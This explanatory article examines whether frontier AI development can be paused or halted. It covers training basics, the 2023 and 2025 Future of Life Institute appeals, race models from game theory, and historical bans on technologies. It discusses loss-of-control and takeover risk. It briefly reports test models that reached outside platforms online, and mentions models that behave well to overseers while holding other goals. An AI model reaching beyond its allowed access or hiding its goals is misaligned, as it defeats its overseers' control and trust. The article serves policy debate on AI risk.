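# Can the development of large language models be halted, and is AGI a gamble between utopia and ruin?

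## What it would mean to stop AI development, and what is at stake

Proposals to stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly target the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and leave other uses of AI alone. Today's frontier models are large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict text by training on vast amounts of it. Further training teaches them to answer questions, reason through problems and operate software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field in the United States, and Meta and Chinese firms such as Alibaba also build large models.

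Supporters of a stop fear that more capable systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Opponents expect the same systems to bring cures and economic growth, and doubt that all rivals would stop together. Their dispute depends on whether anyone can slow or stop this development, and whether the future it leads to really is a gamble between utopia and ruin.

### How a frontier model is made

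A developer needs chips, data and an algorithm to build an AI model. The chips are specialised processors that fill large data centres. Engineers call the work they do compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or number of chips. The data are mostly text and computer code. The algorithm includes the design of a neural network and the procedure that trains it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism helps the model pick out the words that matter most for the meaning of a sentence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

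In pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the total number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A limit on compute therefore limits model size and data together, which is much of its appeal to people who want to regulate training.

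Further training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it worked examples, then set it tasks and reinforce behaviour that passes a check or pleases a human rater. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, happens during post-training. The company then deploys the finished model by running copies of it for customers. Running a finished model is called inference, and extra compute during inference lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

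The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A halt that capped only the first big training run would therefore leave developers two other ways to make a model more capable.

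### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, set the bar at the level of the best humans on almost any task, which is much higher than the level of an ordinary professional.

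Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but its definition also varies, even within one campaign. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the institute's press release for the petition, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Chase Hardin (2026) wrote "most" instead. A law that used Hardin's wording could take effect well before one that used the petition's.

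Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters for any attempt to stop AI development because it could shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence, leaving people less time to react.

Frontier models now advance from month to month. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models in the year from those three companies and Meta. In September, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6 Astra meaningfully approximates AGI (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but the company was describing its own product, and much depends on how AGI is defined. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" on the company's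 scale for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Performance is still uneven. In Anthropic figures reproduced by TecAdmin, the company's new Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but 51.4% on AutomationBench, where a Google model led with 53.9%.

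### Halt, pause and pacing, and who wants which

A halt would stop the creation of more capable models, with no date for resuming. A pause would stop it for a set time, or until developers or governments have met stated conditions. Pacing would deliberately slow development without stopping it. None of these, in its usual form, would take away the models people already use.

A halt and a pause must both forbid training, including any post-training that would take an existing model past the present frontier. Whether they must also restrict chips and algorithms depends on how long they last. If chipmakers and researchers continue their work while training is stopped, the same capability becomes cheaper to train every year, and developers can make one large jump when the stop ends. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous,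 gives the usual name for this, compute overhang. A six-month stop would let only a little of it build up. Over decades, training methods might improve until a laptop could train an advanced model, so a lasting halt must also restrict research and chip production.

Pacing would mainly lengthen the time between one step and the next. Amodei, who proposed it in September 2026, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He conceded that some of the coordination this requires among companies is legally difficult and needs government support. People who believe that nobody knows how to control superintelligence object that approaching it more slowly helps only if someone learns how in the extra time.

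Among the debaters of 2023, Nora Belrose came closest to wanting no restriction at all. She argued that a pause would backfire: laboratories would train in secret on hardware in countries outside the agreement, the least cautious researchers would move to those countries, and safety researchers would have to wait for permission to do their work. She also held that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Her case relies on the belief that alignment is going fairly well, and she cited developers' success in making language models behave. Her critics answered that a model could behave well towards the people who have power over it and still have other goals. According to the account on Astral Codex Ten, nobody settled this point. It is probably the main crux of the debate, since David Manheim, who argued on the other side, came away convinced that the disagreement was mostly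 about predictions and very little about values.

Manheim wanted to stop frontier training until governments had set up an agency to test new models for danger, much as drug regulators test medicines. Others in the debate preferred to save the pause for just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers would have the most informative models to study, and to make it last as long as the leader's advantage allows. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the best pause would last just under two years. But nobody may recognise when dangerous AI is about to arrive, and estimates of a rival's lag are guesses.

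Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, want to ban superintelligence until someone can show it to be safe. They would control advanced chips, including how many an individual may own, and ban the research as well, because further breakthroughs could make superintelligence impossible to prevent. They have drafted a treaty for the ban. They accept that no monitoring regime lasts forever and that the world would eventually need another solution. The hardest objection to their position concerns enforcement. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which Belrose took as evidence that a ban leads towards war between countries that join it and countries that don't.

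A ban "until safety is shown" can be hard to tell from a halt in practice. Like a pause, it has conditions for ending, but if nobody knows how to meet them, it has no foreseeable end.

### The open letter of 2023 and the Statement of 2025

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter contained no method for verifying any of this.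 In its FAQs, the institute later suggested a threshold based on the compute used in a training run and said that products already on the market could stay there.

More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and 27,565 by early May. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (Pranksters had also added false names to the early list.)

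No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", and Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was talking about "slowing down" AI through an international summit in Britain. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was virtue signalling and had damaged its writers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He could point to government action: a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of that the letter caused.

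Even among people who wanted a stop, few defended the six-month term. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people there expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The pause might therefore have achieved little, since it would barely have disrupted the leading developer's work. Amodei has since made a different criticism, that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, though he thinks this has changed.

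The Future of Life Institute's next large appeal proposed a ban with no fixed end date. The Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people had signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later counted more than 71,000. The signatories include the AI researchers Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite ends of US politics; Prince Harry; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An institute newsletter also mentions researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

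Signatories interpret the Statement differently. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll that the institute released with the Statement supports a weaker claim. Hardin reported that 5% of respondents backed the present unregulated development and 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety. The 95% who did not back unregulated development would include people who were undecided or content with a regulated race.

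Developers carried on after this appeal too, though OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in 2026 for its own reasons. It had reported security incidents in which test versions of its models reached outside platforms online, and it resumed training after cutting off the systems' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

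### Why the range of outcomes matters to the case for stopping

People on both sides often describe what comes after AGI as one of two things, a world of abundance or the end of humanity. If that is right, the case for delay reduces to one comparison. Score utopia at 100 and extinction at 0, and suppose that a delay moves five percentage points of probability from extinction to utopia. The delay gains 5. If it costs 2, because people die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner, it is worth having. (All of these numbers are invented.)

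A third possible future, worth 30, is one in which people survive but a small group rules them permanently. A delay that moves the same five percentage points from extinction to this future gains only 1.5, which no longer makes up for what is lost by waiting. A different delay might leave the chance of extinction unchanged and move five points from permanent rule to utopia, for a gain of 3.5. Anyone counting only two outcomes would miss or misclassify that gain, because the chance of ruin would be the only thing a delay could change. In general, the value of a delay is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the change in each one's probability times its worth, minus what is lost by waiting.

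The outcomes in the middle of the list are plausible. On its page for the Statement, the Future of Life Institute names economic obsolescence, disempowerment and losses of freedom as dangers alongside extinction. Some of these might be reversible and others not, and a halt could make some of them more likely, for instance if enforcing it required a government with very intrusive powers. The more the future depends on such outcomes, the more it matters who would control AI during and after a halt, not only whether development can stop.

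## Why developers keep building what they say is dangerous

The heads of some leading AI companies have said publicly that they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and examines why coordination is so difficult.

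These executives also admit the danger is real. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of doom at 10% or more and that Altman has called it "not zero".

### "If we stop, others will not"

Developers usually justify continuing by saying that others would continue anyway. This justifies racing only if three things are true: rivals would continue whatever one developer did, so stopping would change only who builds AGI first; it would be worse for a rival to build it first; and the developer's own racing would not add more danger than its lead removes.

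Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that rivals would continue. Once Washington and Beijing took superintelligence seriously, he wrote, both would see that a lag of months could leave them behind permanently, and any treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy. But every rival can give this reason. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in January, Google and Anthropic each continue partly because the other does, so neither can treat the other's conduct as fixed. Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. Larks, a commenter on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), suggested that a pause by the leading country could slow a follower that copies its models and smuggles its chips.

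Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who rejects the race argument, summarised the fear about who wins in Time in 2023 as the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one might control the future. That is a reason to race only if the safer laboratory can make its system safe. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a careful developer will lose control of it just as a careless one would. The argument is strongest if alignment is hard enough for carelessness to be fatal but easy enough for a careful developer to manage in a hurry.

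The remaining premise, that racing does not add too much danger, is probably the weakest. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), faster development gives each generation of AI systems less time to help with safety research before a more capable one arrives, so less of that research is complete by then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

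Carl Shulman, a researcher who supports international agreements on AI, replied in the discussion of Sharpe's essay. He argued that if the United States slows down alone, China closes the gap, and a close race leaves less room for caution when systems are most dangerous. Both points can be true. A lead helps safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down, and a company or country that keeps racing to preserve its lead never does.

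### How competition eats into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

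A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to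 the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team settles on *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, each team chooses complete safety instead.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

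| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger and more teams usually increase it, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and merging projects. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

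Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 keeps its safety at only 0.3. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer at the lower enmity but more dangerous at full enmity with two teams and µ = 2 (42% against 33%).

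When teams know at least their own capability, they all give up safety, but their places in the race don't change. The most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had kept to full safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among companies. When one shortens its safety testing to release sooner, the others face pressure to do the same, and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the positions they started in.

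The percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. Full enmity is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction, since few people would think a rival's safe success as bad as extinction. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also cannot decline to race, or watch their rivals and respond.

### A game of two developers

A simpler game, again with invented numbers, adds the choice to hold back. Winning alone is worth 1 to a developer and being shut out is worth 0. If both developers hold back, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A developer that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, so racing alone is worth 1 − *q* on average. If both race, assume that the risk is still *q* and that each has an even chance of coming first. One developer's average results are then:

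| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − *q* | (1 − *q*)/2 |

If *q* is 0.2, racing is worth 0.8 against a rival that holds back and 0.4 against one that races. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.4 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

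If *q* is instead 0.6, racing alone is worth only 0.4, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should also race, because racing is then worth 0.2 and holding back is worth nothing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma, and the game becomes one when *q* passes 0.5. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China for superintelligence would be a stag hunt.

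If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. The developer must therefore be more than 67% confident that its rival will hold back when *q* is 0.6, 33% when it is 0.75 and 11% when it is 0.9. This means verification would not have to be perfect, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. But they give an example of how distrust can defeat restraint. A US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence will still build it if it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one and considers that just as bad as losing control.

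The 50% threshold depends on the values in the example, where a catastrophe is as much worse than mutual restraint as winning is better. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general rule. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes the best response to a rival's restraint once the risk passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. By that reckoning, several of the executives who say they are stuck in a race are in a game of trust.

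The same post points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but how much a developer needs to trust its rival does. If a catastrophe is valued at −4 and *q* is 0.2, a developer that values being shut out at 0 needs to be 44% confident that its rival will hold back, while one that values it at −3 needs to be 76% confident. Someone who fears domination by China therefore has good reason to demand stronger proof of compliance, but not to reject an agreement outright.

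Some people would value mutual restraint at less than 0.5, because they think a world without AGI is one of needless disease and poverty. If they value it at 0.2 and put *q* at 0.1, a race in which everyone takes part is worth 0.45 to them. They face no dilemma, because they prefer that race to mutual restraint.

### When developers disagree about the danger

Suppose one developer puts *q* at 0.6 and the other puts it at 0.2. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist can predict this, and it races too because that is the best response to a racing rival. A single optimist, or even a false belief that the other side is optimistic, is enough to bring back the result of the prisoner's dilemma.

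This weakens a common answer to Hunter Ash, a defender of the race argument quoted in the LessWrong post. Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked, but a rival that secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it has already won. The answer is that an agreement in a trust dilemma needs no retaliation, because neither side wants to break it while the other complies. But that is true only if both sides believe the danger is high and know that the other believes it too.

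Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion of Sharpe's essay, thinks this kind of disagreement explains most of what looks like racing. He argues that a catastrophe would kill the people who caused it and that the benefits of AI would spread widely, so each company already weighs most of the costs and benefits to society. On his account, the companies continue because they estimate the risk and the gains differently from their critics, not because a coordination problem forces them to. If he is right, a treaty would address the wrong problem, and better evidence about the risk would help more. But his account doesn't fit Hassabis and Amodei well, since both said they would prefer a joint slowdown to what they are doing now.

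Between countries, the size of the leader's advantage matters as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a leading and a lagging state, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are almost level, the temptation to sprint is strongest. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other sees a small chance to overtake and takes it. A joint moratorium becomes stable if both states rate the cost of losing control highly enough. Roussel and colleagues believe that this perceived cost is rising and cite open letters and opinion polls. Those are weak evidence of what a government would do with its rival close behind. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.)

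In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, but knowing about their conduct can reduce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can see its rival stop will stop too once the danger is high enough, and since each firm knows this, both can stop. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster comes. Partial improvements in detection speed can backfire, because a firm that can detect a stop fairly quickly is tempted to wait for its rival to stop first. Neither firm stops if each strongly suspects that the other never will.

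### What a company stands to gain

A company can accept a large risk without being unusually reckless if it compares that risk only with its own profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the next step raises its future profits by a larger proportion than the chance of disaster. Suppose a new model would raise all future profits by 3% but carries a 1% chance of destroying the company and everything else. Continuing multiplies the company's expected value by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02, so it goes ahead. The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone outside the company. A firm with no rivals would also continue for a while on this reasoning, so rivals' refusal to stop can't be the whole explanation.

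In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable, even though both firms care only about profit. In between, both outcomes are possible. Patience and faster safety research favour pacing. Secrecy favours racing, because a firm that can hide its newest models can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. The model gives more reason for hope than the race argument, but it assumes that firms know exactly how dangerous each step is, while real companies don't know this and disagree about it.

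Developers find it hard to pause because they have to pay for a leading system before it earns anything, and customers can leave when a rival releases a better one. Investors expect growth, so a company that announced an indefinite pause would probably struggle to raise more money, which it needs for its safety researchers as well as its chips. Sharpe puts spending on AI research and development in 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers at a paused laboratory could also take their knowledge to a competitor that was still training frontier models.

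Some developers have motives other than money. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace mentions people who find the project of building minds too interesting to give up, and people who hope that AI will arrive in time to save them from ageing. Even a short delay could take away a living person's chance of a much longer life, though it would matter little to later generations. Others join a laboratory because they think a careful person can do some good there. Grace is sceptical of this last reason because, if superhuman systems will pursue their own goals anyway, it makes little difference who switches them on.

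Barnett is right that developers would die in a catastrophe too, but self-interest gives them reason to consider only their own deaths and losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger to others as a separate cause of excessive speed, alongside impatience and competition with rivals. Even if companies agreed to stop competing, they could still move faster than the public would choose.

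### The inevitability claim and Grace's reply

Some people go further than the race argument and say that AGI is inevitable whatever any developer or government decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, he suggests, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture includes no date, so it is compatible with AGI in 2030 or 2130 and gives no reason to think that trying to delay AGI is pointless.

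Grace's main objection is that economic pressure is weaker than believers in inevitability assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately held back, including human cloning and nuclear energy. She thinks people too often treat a temporary delay as worthless. Yudkowsky has warned that two years after one actor can build AI capable of destroying the world, five more will be able to. Grace answers that even a couple of years would allow more safety research, and that politics and public opinion can change a good deal in that time.

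She argued that AI might not be an arms race well before the recent economic models. In her game, building costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, and doom costs each side 10. With an even chance of doom, building alone yields −1 on average, while each side gets 0 if neither builds. If the rival builds, however, building too (−6) is better than not building (−10). Her payoffs leave out the good that safe AI might do for both sides, so they make restraint look better than it would to an optimist.

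Grace also questions whether racing is always the best response to a rival that races. In another of her models, the rival puts everything into capability, and the other side can invest in safety research that helps the rival half as much as it helps the side doing it. Investing fully in safety means certainly losing the race, but in this model it is the best choice even when unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, because it gets the winner halfway to safety. This depends on the rival using the research, which a reckless one might not do.

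Grace thinks much coordinated behaviour is unlike the world treaty people imagine, which everybody would be constantly tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, and no treaty forbids it. If building AGI were very likely to kill the people who built it, good information might be enough to stop most of them. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admits she has little evidence for this.

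She returned to the subject in two short posts in April 2026. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) compares the companies to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy agents are inside. The fact that all of them are hurrying is no evidence that hurrying is good for them. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to a mutual pause. They are rich, powerful and persuasive, and she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the agreement. China's leader is one of those people, but she sees no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk or doesn't care about the danger to his own country.

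Later events have tested part of this argument. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support for Amodei's proposal to pace development, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. November's flagship releases don't refute Grace, because pacing allows new models and two months is a short time. But the four men now publicly agree on a direction, and no mutual pause has followed.

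Shulman's view of the difficulty seems more realistic. He accepts that the US and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies if they believe that AI could overthrow them. But he thinks a government needs far more conviction to restrain its companies when a foreign rival is close behind, so persuading executives is only part of the task. Developers also take many small steps rather than making a single choice between building and not building. Most of these steps bring useful products and no disaster, so someone who expects a catastrophe eventually can still believe that the next model is safe.

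Grace's answer to these objections depends heavily on historical examples, and the closest ones differ from AI in an important respect. Many countries restricted human cloning without an explicit agreement between them, but none of their governments had reason to fear that a rival with clones would soon dominate the world.

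## Technologies that were held back, and what they show

People who think AI cannot be stopped often appeal to history. Kevin Kelly, in *The Futility of Prohibition*, looked for every official ban on a technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the past thousand years and found only about 40. Few lasted long, and he concludes that "Prohibitions are in effect postponements". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, similarly expects no major power to give up an AI capability that its adversaries are pursuing.

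Kelly's chart of how long bans last is flawed because it includes only bans that have ended, so a ban still in force can never count as evidence that bans last. The evidence from older cases is also uncertain. Kelly says that Japan outlawed guns for a century, while the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), says 250 years. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, doubts that China's bans on sea trade lasted as long or worked as well as people claim. The cases since 1945 are better documented and more similar to AI.

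### Gene splicing in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might have carried dangerous genes into people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974), eleven American scientists asked researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were judging potential risks and had little data.

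The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Nobody had inspected any laboratories, but Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. Private companies followed them voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

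Commercial interests had already begun to complicate the restraint on gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the call for that moratorium. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, a researcher working on the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His group kept studying the resulting bacteria after learning of the breach, but eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread.

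Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest now plays a larger role. The scientists of 1974 also postponed a few kinds of experiment for a matter of months, and most expected to resume. Opponents of an AI pause can fairly point out that the danger turned out to be greatly exaggerated, and that biologists have since run hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

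### Cloning and gene-edited babies

The announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 led many countries to ban human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. They never agreed on a binding global ban, partly because the same technique can produce embryos for medical research, which some governments wanted to allow. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, was still discussing the matter in 2015, according to *The global governance of human cloning*. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a human clone exists. Sandberg says this is because hardly anybody wants one. Differing national laws can apparently hold for decades when so few people want to break them.

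More people want to edit the genes of embryos, because this could spare children an inherited disease. Scientists call this germline editing because the edits pass to later generations. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries forbid it by law. China relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce, when the scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. No regulator had stopped him, but a court then sentenced him to three years in prison. Prominent scientists called for a moratorium, and China later made the practice a crime.

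Commercial pressure to end this restraint is growing. Two US companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working on embryo editing, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). American law still forbids using edited embryos to make babies. The tools have also improved. The method He Jiankui used cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause large unintended changes, while a newer method, base editing, can change a single letter. Hunt quotes a biologist who thought embryo editing was a non-starter six years ago and now thinks it could become possible. If embryo editing becomes safe, the main reason for the restraint will be gone.

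### Weapons that rivals agreed to limit

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 188 member states and no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union joined at the start but broke the treaty with a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Part of the programme was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, whose laboratories worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, but they had no right to inspect. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President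 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention still seems to have done some good. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that in its fifty years there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another. But states had other reasons not to use biological weapons. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and nuclear powers already had a better deterrent. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet programme is a bad sign for AI because the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades over a weapon that the United States had thought it could do without.

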